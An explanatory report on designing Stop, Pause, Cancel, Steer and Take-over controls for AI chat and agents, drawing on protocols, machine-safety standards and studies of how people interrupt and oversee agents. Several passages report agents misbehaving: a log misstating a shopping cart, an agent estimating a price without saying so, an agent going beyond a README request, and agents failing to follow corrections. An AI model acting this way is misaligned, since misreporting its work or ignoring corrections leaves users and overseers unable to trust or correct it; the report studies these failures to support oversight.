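# Designing stop, pause and cancel controls for AI that is generating or acting

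## What happens when someone presses Stop

An AI system can spend from a few seconds to several hours on one request, writing an answer or taking actions such as sending mail, editing files or buying things. A stop control is the button, key or command that lets a person halt it partway through. The control is simple on the screen, but several separate programs share the work, often on computers that belong to different companies, and the stop signal has to pass from one to the next before all the work stops.

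The reasoning behind a Stop control long predates chatbots. Nielsen's *Enhancing the Explanatory Power of Usability Heuristics* compared several published sets of interface-design rules with a database of real usability problems and derived nine rules that best explained the problems. One of them is "user control and freedom". Nielsen Norman Group's *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics* explains that people often do things by mistake and need a clearly marked "emergency exit".

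Early chat products had no Stop button. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and added "Stop generating" in the update of 9 January 2023. Windows Central's *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate* (2023) reproduces the release notes, in which OpenAI credits users' feedback, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Update Brings Improved Accuracy* (2023) calls the feature heavily requested. Anthropic's chatbot Claude 3 got its button later, after what one employee called "countless requests", according to Tom's Guide's *You can finally make Claude 3 shut up*. In all these products, Stop only had to cut off text that someone no longer wanted to read. According to the interface-pattern catalogue Shape of AI, this saved the person from waiting before trying a different prompt.

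### How a chat answer arrives

A language model takes in text and produces more text as tokens, small units that are often fragments of words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model produces tokens one after another, so software can turn the first ones into readable text while the model is still working on the rest. The answer travels over the network as a stream of small events. In Bolin's sample, the answer "forty-two!" arrives as two events, "forty-" and then "two!", and another event marks the response as complete.

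To stop a streamed answer, the program on the person's side stops reading the stream and closes the connection. The text that has already arrived can stay on the screen, and the rest never appears. The model itself may keep running. A participant in the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT's "Stop Generating" function* claims that the server still computes the whole answer after the browser aborts the request. This is a user's claim, not OpenAI's, and providers may well differ. It makes little difference to the reader, because although some computing may be wasted, nothing outside the conversation has changed.

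### How an agent works

A model on its own can only write text. To search a mailbox or send a reply, it needs a program around it, called a *harness*. An agent is a model and a harness running in a loop. According to Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a harness has to build each request to the model, run the tools that the model's replies call for, decide which actions need the person's permission, store the conversation, recover from failures and show the person what happened.

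The loop starts when the harness sends the model the person's instruction and a list of available tools. The model's reply contains either a finished answer or a *tool call*, which is structured text that specifies a tool and what to do with it. If there is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call, and then the person can type again.

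In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit, a person asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The model's first reply calls for a test run, which turns up three failures. The second calls for the contents of two files. The third calls for an edit and another test run, which passes. The fourth reports the fix and has no tool call. One instruction led to four requests to the model, without anyone pressing anything in between. Larger jobs chain dozens of tool calls, and Bolin mentions hundreds.

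A *step* is one request to the model plus the tool calls that follow from it. A *turn* is everything from the person's message until the harness gives control back. "Turn" can be confusing in product documentation because Anthropic uses it for a single pass through the loop, which is a step in this report, while Bolin uses it for the whole run.

### An inbox, halfway through

In a hypothetical case, a person asks an assistant to tidy an inbox, which involves archiving 300 newsletters and sending 12 replies. The model makes one tool call to archive all the newsletters, and the tool processes two a second. Meanwhile, the harness sends the replies one at a time, each through a separate tool call. The person presses Stop after 70 seconds. By then, the tool has archived 140 newsletters and five replies have gone out. A sixth has gone to the mail server, which has not yet responded.

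| | Done | Outcome unknown | Not started | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletters to archive | 140 | 0 | 160 | 300 |
| Replies to send | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 |

The table shows a simplified case in which the archiving tool stops as soon as the person presses Stop, and no newsletter is left partly archived. Real software rarely works this way, because several components sit between the button and the mail server, and any one of them can stop while the next keeps running.

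### From the button to the mail server

A press of Stop first has to get from the screen to the harness. In a simple command-line agent, the two may be a single program. In other products they are separate. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes how an app built on Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, passes messages through a transport layer to another program, which runs the loop. Pressing Stop then has to send a message too. The Agent Client Protocol's *Cancellation*, part of a standard for connecting code editors to agents, sets out what should happen next. The agent stops waiting for answers to any permission questions it has asked the person, and should withdraw those questions. It aborts the active work, sends its last updates, and only then reports that it is idle, with "cancelled" as the reason. This order matters for the screen's designer, because a display that switches to "Stopped"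 as soon as someone presses the button shows only that they pressed it.

Next, the harness stops starting tool calls and sending requests to the model. In the inbox example, this prevents the six replies that have not started. It doesn't stop the archiving, because that tool call began more than a minute ago and covers the whole list. If the harness only exits the loop, the tool will archive the other 160 newsletters over the next 80 seconds while the screen shows the assistant as idle.

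The harness can also close its connection to the model provider, as a chat program does. If the model is halfway through writing a tool call when the user presses Stop, the harness must discard the fragment rather than run it. Anthropic warns programmers that messages from an interrupted task stay in the stream, and that they must read these messages before reading the response to a new request. A program that skips this step will present the old task's output as the new answer.

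Passing the stop from the harness to a tool is harder. Many tools are separate programs, which the harness often reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools. Under the protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), the harness cancels a request by sending a notification with the request's identifier and, optionally, a reason. Over a web connection, closing the response stream also cancels the request. The tool's server should then stop the work, free its resources and send no response. But it may ignore the notification if it does not recognise the request, has already completed the work, or cannot cancel it.

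Under those rules, the harness can't tell for up to 80 seconds whether the archiving tool has cancelled the work or ignored the notification, because the tool is silent in both cases. If a result then arrives, the standard advises the harness to ignore it, even though it would show that the cancellation had not taken effect. On the link it governs, the Agent Client Protocol instead requires a reply to the original request whether or not the cancellation worked. Support for cancelling single requests is optional, however, because some programs can't react to a message while they are busy. A designer who wants to know what happened to the 160 newsletters may therefore have to count what is still in the inbox rather than rely on the tool's replies.

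A program can also report a cancellation too early. In the Ruby toolkit for the Model Context Protocol, the calling program reports a call as cancelled regardless of whether the request or the cancellation reaches the server first, so it can treat the call as finished while both messages are still on the network. Joshi's own harness reported a command as aborted while the command ran to completion.

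The last link runs from the tool to an outside service, here the mail server. A program that sends an email transmits the text, marks the end with a line holding a single dot, and waits for the server to confirm that it has accepted the message. If the program disconnects before sending the dot, no mail goes out. Disconnecting afterward can't be relied on to stop the message, because the server may already have accepted it and be about to deliver it. The sixth reply is somewhere in this wait for confirmation. In *Duplicate messages and SMTP*, Partridge (1988) described how some programs waited only a minute or two before trying again, so a recipient could get the same message more than once. Partridge recommended waiting at least five minutes, and thought ten not unreasonable.

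### What a stop can no longer reach

A *side effect* is a change that an action makes outside the conversation, such as an archived newsletter or a sent email reply. Stopping a chat response has few consequences because the partial answer left on the screen is not a side effect. Agents do cause side effects, so their Stop controls, unlike early chat buttons, also have to handle changes already made and show them accurately.

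Each action has a *commit point*, after which the program that started the action can no longer withdraw it. For the email, this is the final dot. Passing the commit point does not always make a change permanent. The 140 archived newsletters are past theirs, but a second action can move them back to the inbox, whereas the assistant has no reliable way to remove a sent reply from someone else's mailbox. After a stop, the person may therefore be able to reverse one side effect but not another, even if the two look alike in a progress list ("archived", "sent").

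An *in-flight action* is one that has started but whose outcome is not yet known. An action can be in flight before or after its commit point. The sixth reply is past its commit point, so the tool cannot call it back, and the server has not confirmed accepting it. Listing it as sent would be a guess, and listing it as stopped would be a worse guess, because the person might then send it again and create the duplicate that Partridge described. Joshi's rule for a tool call cut short by a crash is to record "outcome unknown, check before repeating". The same wording suits a reply like this one, which was in flight when the person pressed Stop.

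### What the person needs to know

Users do not see these links and should not have to. They need answers to three questions, and a good control provides each answer when the question comes up.

Someone about to press Stop needs to know what it will do. If an AI tool has archived 140 newsletters from an inbox, Stop could leave them in the archive or bring them back. Here, stopping means starting nothing new, ending whatever the software can end and keeping the finished work, so the newsletters would stay archived. Pausing and cancelling do different things. The person may have only a moment to tell the three controls apart, while the tool archives two more newsletters every second.

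Someone who has just pressed Stop wants to know whether it worked. A button that changes colour at once can show only that the press registered. The screen should not suggest that the archiving tool has halted until something further along the stop request's path confirms it.

Then they need to know how things were left: 140 newsletters are in the archive, five replies were delivered to the mail server, 160 newsletters and six replies are untouched, and someone will have to check one reply.

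## When people interrupt an AI, and why

Programmers adopted agents before most people did, so most of the evidence on interruptions comes from them. Two large studies counted interruptions in the logs of coding sessions. Studies of people using agents to shop, search and book things on the web are far smaller, but the researchers could ask participants what they had noticed and why they stepped in.

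### How often people interrupt

The most extensive figures are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People who had used it for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced people did so in around 9%. These percentages are for whole turns, not single steps.

The experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did it in more than 40%.

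The same people check less and interrupt more, and Anthropic thinks this is because they have changed how they supervise. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens and rarely needs Stop, but someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. One reason to switch, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is that people who click "approve" all day develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

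This explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and the default settings push newcomers towards approving each action. The heaviest users may also have been unusual from the start. Everyone in the comparison signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Interruptions also don't always rise with experience, especially if the agent is improving at the same time. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

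*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had installed a tool that records their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, about 69% of the total, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. The rate varied from 3.5% to 5.2% depending on how much of the final code the agent had written, and stayed fairly steady from January to September 2026.

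The true rate among these developers could be higher, because the tool saves a log only when the developer commits code (saves a version of it to the project's history). If someone stops the agent in disgust and throws the work away, the session is not recorded in the dataset. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common problems was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had delivered anything useful. Similar sessions that never reached a commit would be missing.

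Most objections come after the agent has finished. Baumann and colleagues counted as "pushback" any later message in which the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that the result was broken. They found it after roughly 46% of prompts, about ten times the interruption rate. A language model identified the pushback, and its labels matched people's 79% of the time in a test on 100 messages. Even if the other 21% were all wrongly counted as pushback, the true figure would be about 25%, still more than five times the interruption rate.

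A designer who measures dissatisfaction by counting presses of Stop will therefore miss most of it. Programmers can often wait until the end of a turn to complain, because turns are short (the median was about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and 20 seconds in SWE-chat) and they can discard bad code before anyone else uses it. But if an assistant sends a dozen emails in one turn, a complaint at the end comes too late to stop them.

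### What they interrupt for

Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause. These are the commonest:

| Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing | 7% |
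| To change the requirements partway through | 5% |

The list covers about two-thirds of cases, and Claude inferred the reasons from the logs without anyone asking the users. The range of reasons still matters for design. Somebody who interrupts with a missing fact probably wants the agent to carry on with better information, while a user who wants to run the tests themselves needs it to wait. If the only control is Stop, both have to halt the work before explaining what they want.

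In one example from SWE-chat, a developer asked for a change to a project's README, the file that introduces the project, but the agent began running installation commands. The developer interrupted to correct it, repeating the request word for word.

Interruptions also cluster at the point when an agent has finished a plan. Claude Code can draft a plan before it changes anything, and it makes a particular tool call when the plan is ready. That call accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls in SWE-chat but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often read the finished plan and redirect the agent before it touches the code. Interrupting then wastes the least work because there are no changes to undo, but users lose that opportunity when an agent starts work without showing a plan.

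### Whether the agent asks first

An agent that asks a question at the right time can save the person from having to interrupt. The two coding studies appear to differ on how often agents ask questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found fewer questions than interruptions, and were surprised by the gap between their figure and Anthropic's.

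| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions compared | 500,000 Claude Code sessions | The Claude Code part of almost 18,000 sessions |
| People | Claude Code users in general | Developers who chose to publish their logs (589 in the full dataset) |
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Results divided by | Complexity of the task | Share of the code the agent wrote |
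| Agent asks for clarification | More often than people interrupt | 3.0% to 3.2% of turns |
| Person interrupts | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 3.5% to 5.2% of turns |

The interruption rates are fairly close, so the studies differ mostly in how often the agent asks questions. The researchers may have counted different things. Baumann and colleagues illustrate clarification with a tool call that shows the user a question and a set of possible answers. Anthropic's list of reasons for Claude to stop is broader and includes offering a choice of approaches (35%), gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21%) and requesting passwords or access (12%). An agent can do all of these by ending its turn with a typed question, which a count of tool calls would miss.

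How often agents ask questions also depends on the kind of work. In SWE-chat, they asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, but in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. A sample with more large jobs that involve writing or changing code would contain more questions, which fits Anthropic's finding that questions become more common as tasks get harder.

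The published figures don't settle which happens more often across all coding work, and they provide little evidence about whether the questions are useful. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An agent's questions can't replace a Stop control, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may not realize it needs to ask.

### Stepping in and handing back

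*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of interventions outside programming. In the study, 20 people aged 20 to 30 each carried out 20 web tasks with an agent that worked inside their browser. The researchers set ten of the tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and participants chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the person could let it proceed, pause it or take over. This is much closer supervision than most agents get, so its intervention rates can't be compared with those from coding.

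People did a modest share of the work. On the set tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 actions and the person took 1.6, and the person was in control for 24 of the 117 seconds. On the tasks that participants chose, the agent averaged 6.1 actions and the person 0.9. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because the averages imply about 500 human actions across the 400 tasks, while the paper's text gives 1,476.

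People varied in whether they handed control back to the agent. Guo and colleagues grouped participants by how often they intervened, how much they did, how late they did it and whether the agent acted again afterwards. One group rarely intervened. Another waited until late in the task and then usually finished it themselves. A "collaborative" group made short corrections early on and consistently gave control back, while a "hands-on" group intervened often and swapped control with the agent throughout. With only 20 participants, these four groups describe the sample rather than users in general. But they show that a product can't assume people will always hand control back after intervening, or that they never will.

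Participants said they stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, repeated a useless action, or got stuck on drop-down menus or CAPTCHAs. Some took over before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they might not be able to reverse, particularly if an earlier attempt at the task had failed.

In other cases, people interrupted because their instruction was incomplete. They asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and only realised they cared about the brand when they saw the agent choosing one. The agent could not have prevented that interruption by following the original request more carefully.

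Guo and colleagues also tried to predict interventions, so that the agent could ask at the moments when a person would otherwise step in. Their best model predicted about 22% of the interventions in the test data, and half of the interventions it predicted did not happen. Its overall accuracy was 85.3%, but a program that never predicts an intervention would score the same, because people left most actions alone. Sixteen people who tried an agent with this kind of prediction rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier group had rated the ordinary version. The higher ratings are encouraging for having the agent ask questions, but people still need a control they can use at any time, because the model misses nearly four in five interventions.

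### What people fail to notice

These counts all leave out people who should have interrupted but didn't. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied that problem in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, a running log of its actions and a live view of the page. They ran three studies of 12 people each. Participants in the first two worked for a large technology firm and already knew something about agents, so they were probably better prepared than the general public.

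In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once. The person and agent together got a pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, a list of tuna recipes in five of ten, and a comparison of aquarium ticket prices in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents could ask for a different price. Two people spotted this, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching.

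Eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back. But the agent's record of its work made it hard to catch up. Nine complained that the text, plans or screenshots were long-winded, repetitive or hard to follow, and one said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back". The log could also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, it listed three items in the cart when the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log.

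A shorter record helps only if it keeps the information people need to judge the result. In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave people finished tasks and three kinds of summary, and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the exact differences mean little. The participants' comments explain the pattern better. Several who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart can clearly show a sensible sequence of steps but hide the step that went wrong.

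The third study tested a new display built around requirements and assumptions. Its effects are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People found errors faster with the new display (*g* = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). With 12 participants these estimates are rough, but the last one should worry anyone designing a progress screen, because a tidier display may lead people to think they have checked the work when they haven't.

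A programmer who looks away from an agent for ten minutes may still catch its mistake before release. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. Besides watching the agent in real time, they set limits beforehand, worked out plans with it and reviewed the results afterwards. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

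The interruption rates per turn, the rise with experience, the breakdown of reasons, the pushback figure and the cluster of interruptions after planning come only from programmers. These findings may not apply to tasks such as email, where there is no test suite and the recipient may read the message within seconds. Anthropic cautions that supervision may change more slowly, or take another form, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. The web studies cover tasks other than programming, but they offer little evidence about people who leave an agent running all afternoon.

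### Designing for someone who looks in now and then

People who check an agent occasionally need to understand its state in a few seconds. The assistant tidying an inbox might show a line such as "140 of 300 newsletters archived, 5 of 12 replies sent, 1 unconfirmed". The pizza order is another reason to take these numbers from the mailbox and mail server, not from the agent's own report.

A user can't tell from a count alone whether the assistant is archiving the right messages. If it treats every message with an unsubscribe link as a newsletter, including those from a child's school, the user could watch the total reach 300 without seeing the problem. If the screen shows that assumption next to the count, they might catch it at first glance. The third Magentic-UI study is a reason to test this with real users, and to measure the errors they catch as well as how confident they feel.

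Even with a good display, many people will press Stop late. Someone who stops the inbox assistant after 70 seconds still needs a way to bring back 140 newsletters, and after 150 seconds the archiving is finished, so pressing Stop has no effect. Interruption controls therefore need to include undo, at least for changes that the software can reverse. Four participants in the first Magentic-UI study asked for a more precise kind of undo that would let them return to the step where the error occurred, change it and have the agent continue from there.

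Email replies need protection before they go out. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public API were irreversible, and gave emailing a customer as an example. Someone building a coding agent may find that figure reassuring, since software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. But it doesn't indicate the risk in an inbox, where 12 of the 13 tool calls that change something send mail.

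## Choosing which controls to offer

People interrupt an AI for different reasons, so one control may not suit them all. Even if a product has only one, the designer has to decide what the software must do when someone uses it.

### Five controls and their promises

*Stop* prevents the agent from starting anything new and keeps the finished work. *Pause* also prevents anything new from starting, but keeps the task ready to continue from where it was. *Cancel* ends the task and puts things back as they were before it began. *Steer* lets the user correct the agent while it works, without ending the task. *Take over* halts the agent and lets the user do the next part by hand in the same place.

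*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses a self-parking car to show how interventions differ. A driver who sees small children coming can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, the driver can take over and park by hand, or steer the system by telling it to turn sooner. The driver can also stop the task and leave the car where it is, or cancel it and have the car return to where it started.

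The differences come down to four promises:

| Control | New steps | Action in flight | Work already done | Continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | None start | The software ends it if it can, and reports the outcome | Stays | Only through a new request |
| Pause | None start until the person continues | Finishes, or halts where it can pick up again | Stays | From the same place |
| Cancel | None start | The software ends it, or reverses it afterwards | Goes back to how it was | No |
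| Steer | Keep starting, with the correction | Finishes | Stays, unless the correction covers it | The task never halts |
| Take over | None start while the person has control | Ends before the person gets control | Stays | From wherever the person leaves it, if they hand back |

A product should offer a control only while it can keep all four of that control's promises. In the inbox example, pressing Stop or Pause after 70 seconds leaves the mailbox in the same condition, but after a pause the harness still has the list of 160 newsletters and six replies, and the user can continue the job with one press. Cancel would have to restore the 140 archived newsletters and recall the five sent replies. The software can't recall a sent reply, so the Cancel button should disappear once the first one goes out.

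Taking over also requires a workspace that the person and the agent share, such as a browser window. If the agent sends email through a direct connection to the server, there is no screen to take over. The person would have to open their own email program, and unless the agent has halted, both might answer the same message.

When users steer an assistant, it can be unclear how long a correction should last. "Leave the school's messages alone" could apply to this tidy-up or to every future one. Herrmann treats interventions as temporary and argues that people who have to intervene routinely should replace or reconfigure the system. On the same principle, an assistant can apply a correction to the current task and offer to save it as a standing rule.

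### Which controls to show when

The useful controls change as the task moves between states:

| State | What is happening | Controls to show |
|---|---|---|
| Running | The agent is starting steps | Stop, Pause, Take over, message box |
| Waiting for approval | A question is open, and other actions may still be running | Allow, Refuse, Stop |
| Pausing | Nothing new starts, but an action is still in flight | Stop |
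| Paused | Nothing is running, and the task can continue | Continue, Stop, Take over, message box |
| Stopping | Nothing new starts, and the software is ending what it can | A status line, then Force stop if it takes too long |
| Stopped | The task ended early | Message box, Undo where possible |
| Finished | The task ran to its end | Message box, Undo where possible |
| Failed | An error ended the task | Try again, message box, Undo where possible |

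A task begins in the running state. It moves to waiting for approval when the agent needs permission, and returns to running when the person answers. Pause moves the task to pausing, and it becomes paused only when the current action has finished or halted. If that action was the last one, the task goes straight from pausing to finished. Stop works in any state before the task has ended, including paused, and moves the task to stopping and then to stopped. An error can end the task at any point before it finishes or stops.

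While the assistant waits for approval of one action, its other work may continue. If it asks whether to send a reply, the archiving tool may still be running, so Stop has to stay on the screen beside Allow and Refuse. Joshi lists two faults that can occur when someone presses Stop at this point. The question may remain on screen, and a late press of Allow then runs the action after the stop. Or the harness may report the stop to the model as a denial of permission, and the model will later avoid an action that nobody refused.

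The word "Stopped" also needs a reason beside it, because people are not the only cause of a stop. Joshi's list of causes includes a step limit, a spending cap and a safety stop. If no reason is shown, a run that ended early can look successful. In Joshi's own harness, when the connection to the model closed without a reason, the partial answer appeared on screen as complete.

### Halting at once or finishing first

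When someone presses Stop, the software can interrupt the current action or let it finish. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) treat this choice as an open question for agents in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. Engineers who build machines have worked on it for much longer.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains that a category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the moving parts, while a category 1 stop uses the power to bring them to rest and then cuts it. A category 2 stop also uses the power to bring them to rest, but leaves it on.

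When a category 0 stop cuts the power to a robot arm, each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. Category 2 is unsuitable for shutdown in the event of danger, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency-stop standard also known as ISO 13850, provides for categories 0 and 1 and leaves the choice between them to a risk assessment. In either category, the stop must not create additional hazards.

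Each category has a rough equivalent in software. Killing the tool's process and closing its connections resembles category 0. Letting the tool finish its current item and then ending it resembles category 1. A pause resembles category 2, because the task stops in an orderly way and stays ready to resume.

The comparison is limited because cutting the power acts directly on a motor, while killing a program on the person's computer doesn't stop a mail server from delivering a message it has already accepted. Killing the program can also leave work half done, such as a partly written file. The fastest stop is therefore best only when a half-finished action is harmless.

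For the other cases, a better rule than "finish the current step" is to finish the smallest unit of work that leaves things in order, because steps vary so much in size. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that one command or one call to another program can replace many clicks and keystrokes. In the inbox, letting the archiving call finish would mean archiving another 160 newsletters, whereas finishing the current newsletter takes half a second.

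Some actions never finish because a program has hung or a server doesn't answer. A controlled stop therefore needs a deadline, after which the software either interrupts the action automatically or offers Force stop. The screen should then list that action as uncertain.

ISO's rules also require an emergency stop to stay in force until someone deliberately resets it. No start command may work in the meantime, and the reset itself must not start the machine. Software should likewise run nothing after a stop until the person asks for it, but a late approval or a queued message can easily restart the work. Joshi describes a harness that keeps its crash-recovery marker even after a deliberate stop, so the next launch continues the job the person ended.

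### Matching the stop to the work

For text answers, a Stop button and a message box are enough. Stop can take effect immediately because finishing the sentence gains nothing. A pause control adds little, since people can read at their own speed whether or not the model is still writing.

For a reversible batch, such as archiving, the software should finish the current item and then stop. Pause is useful if the batch runs long enough for someone to check a few results and then let it continue. The software can also offer cancel if it can undo every change in the task.

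Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, need safeguards before they are committed. The product can ask for approval or hold the action for a few seconds so that the user has time to press Stop. If the user does so before the action is committed, the software should halt at once. After that point, it should keep the connection open and wait for a response, because closing it would only lose the confirmation of whether the email was sent. ISO makes a similar point about machines, where an emergency stop complements other safeguards and must not replace them.

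A background job may run for hours with nobody watching. Stopping it can waste a lot of work, so Pause matters more here than elsewhere, and the job should save its progress often enough for a pause to take effect quickly. The designer must also decide whether Stop in the conversation ends the jobs it started. One of Joshi's options lets them continue if the harness notifies the model. The person needs to know too, because they may reasonably think that Stop ended everything. It is safer to end those jobs by default and give each one its own Stop for people who want to end only that job.

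Many tasks mix these kinds of work, and people shouldn't have to tell them apart before pressing Stop. In the inbox, one press should let the tool finish its current newsletter, drop the six replies it hasn't started, and keep waiting for the mail server's response about the reply already being sent.

### When someone types instead of pressing

People also send messages while an agent is working. Joshi describes three ways a harness can handle such a message. It can queue the message for the next turn, which is simple, but the model doesn't receive it until then. It can add the message to the running turn at the next step, which makes steering possible. Or it can refuse the message while the turn is closing, which avoids a race in which the turn ends just as the message arrives, but the person has to send it again.

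A message typed while the AI is working can wait in a queue or join the running turn. Users can't tell which will happen unless the product shows them, and a wrong guess can have serious consequences. If the product queues the message, someone who types "stop, those are from my daughter's school" has not stopped anything. Follow-up requests, such as "then draft a summary", belong in the queue, and corrections belong in the running turn. Software can't always tell them apart, so the person should be able to see where a message will go and change it.

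Even a message added at the next step may arrive too late. If the model issued the archiving call and all 12 reply calls together, the 13 calls form a single step, which lasts until the archiving ends. A correction typed after 70 seconds would reach the model 80 seconds later, with every newsletter archived and most of the replies sent. The harness can shorten the wait by checking for new messages before each tool call. It would then skip the calls that haven't started, mark them as "did not run" and send the correction to the model. The archiving call would keep running, so a user who wants to end it still needs Stop.

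Messages can also get lost or arrive twice, especially if the window, the harness and other agents each keep their own queue. Joshi's rule is that each message reaches the model in exactly one request, appears in exactly one place on the screen and survives a restart. The delivery and restart parts passed tests, but only in Joshi's own harness. If messages are still queued when the person presses Stop, the harness should keep them and ask the person before sending them, because sending them would start the work again.

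#### How well agents take a correction

An agent may receive a correction and still not follow it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test called InterruptBench from 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. They had a language model split each task into an opening request and a later message, and checked the results by hand. The later message added a requirement, revised a mistake or retracted a detail, and the agent couldn't reliably get the right answer without it. By default, the message arrived 60% of the way through the actions the agent had taken when given only the opening request, and the agent continued from the page it was on.

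The table shows the share of tasks each model completed. In the last column, the user sent updates in three messages of mixed types.

| Model | Added requirement never sent | Added requirement sent | Three mixed updates sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | 24% |
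| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | 14% |

Corrections clearly helped. The gap was even wider for revisions, where Opus's success rate rose from 2% to 54%. Retractions made less difference to the success rate because agents often reached the right answer without them. Their main benefit was that agents finished sooner. But the best model still failed almost half of the tasks after a single correction. The comparison runs never received the correction, so these figures measure how much a late correction helps, not how much harm the delay did. The agents would have failed some of the tasks even with complete instructions from the start.

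An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. In one run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong journey. In a successful run, it changed the field and had the map recalculate the route. An agent's acknowledgement is therefore weak evidence that a correction has worked, and the person needs to see the changed setting or the new result.

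Most of the improvement came within about ten actions of the correction, and success rates then levelled off. On tasks like these, someone who sees no change after ten actions probably has little reason to keep waiting. Runs that failed both with and without the correction tended to generate more text after it, on average 2,624 extra tokens for Haiku, so more output doesn't necessarily mean the agent is adapting.

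These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. None of the messages were requests for an agent to stop or to undo a side effect. The results support letting users steer, but they also show why Stop has to stay available after a user has steered.

### What products offer

Feng and colleagues examined 22 agent systems, including commercial products and research prototypes. They describe two ways for people to regain control, interruption and takeover, but don't count how many systems have each. The takeover controls vary widely. In OpenAI's Operator, people take control by hovering over the agent's browser, and in Orca, a research browser, they hover over the agent's cursor. ChatGPT agent puts the option in a menu. In Cocoa, a research assistant, each step of the plan has a switch that assigns the step to the person or the agent, so people can take over before the work begins.

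*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that act on their own had none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The other six fall into neither group. Some business platforms only let an administrator stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use, which is excessive when the problem is a single bad email.

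Some highly autonomous products lacked steering. Staufer and colleagues found that users of five of the 30 agents, including Perplexity's Comet and the Browser Use agent, could not easily intervene between sending a request and the end of the task.

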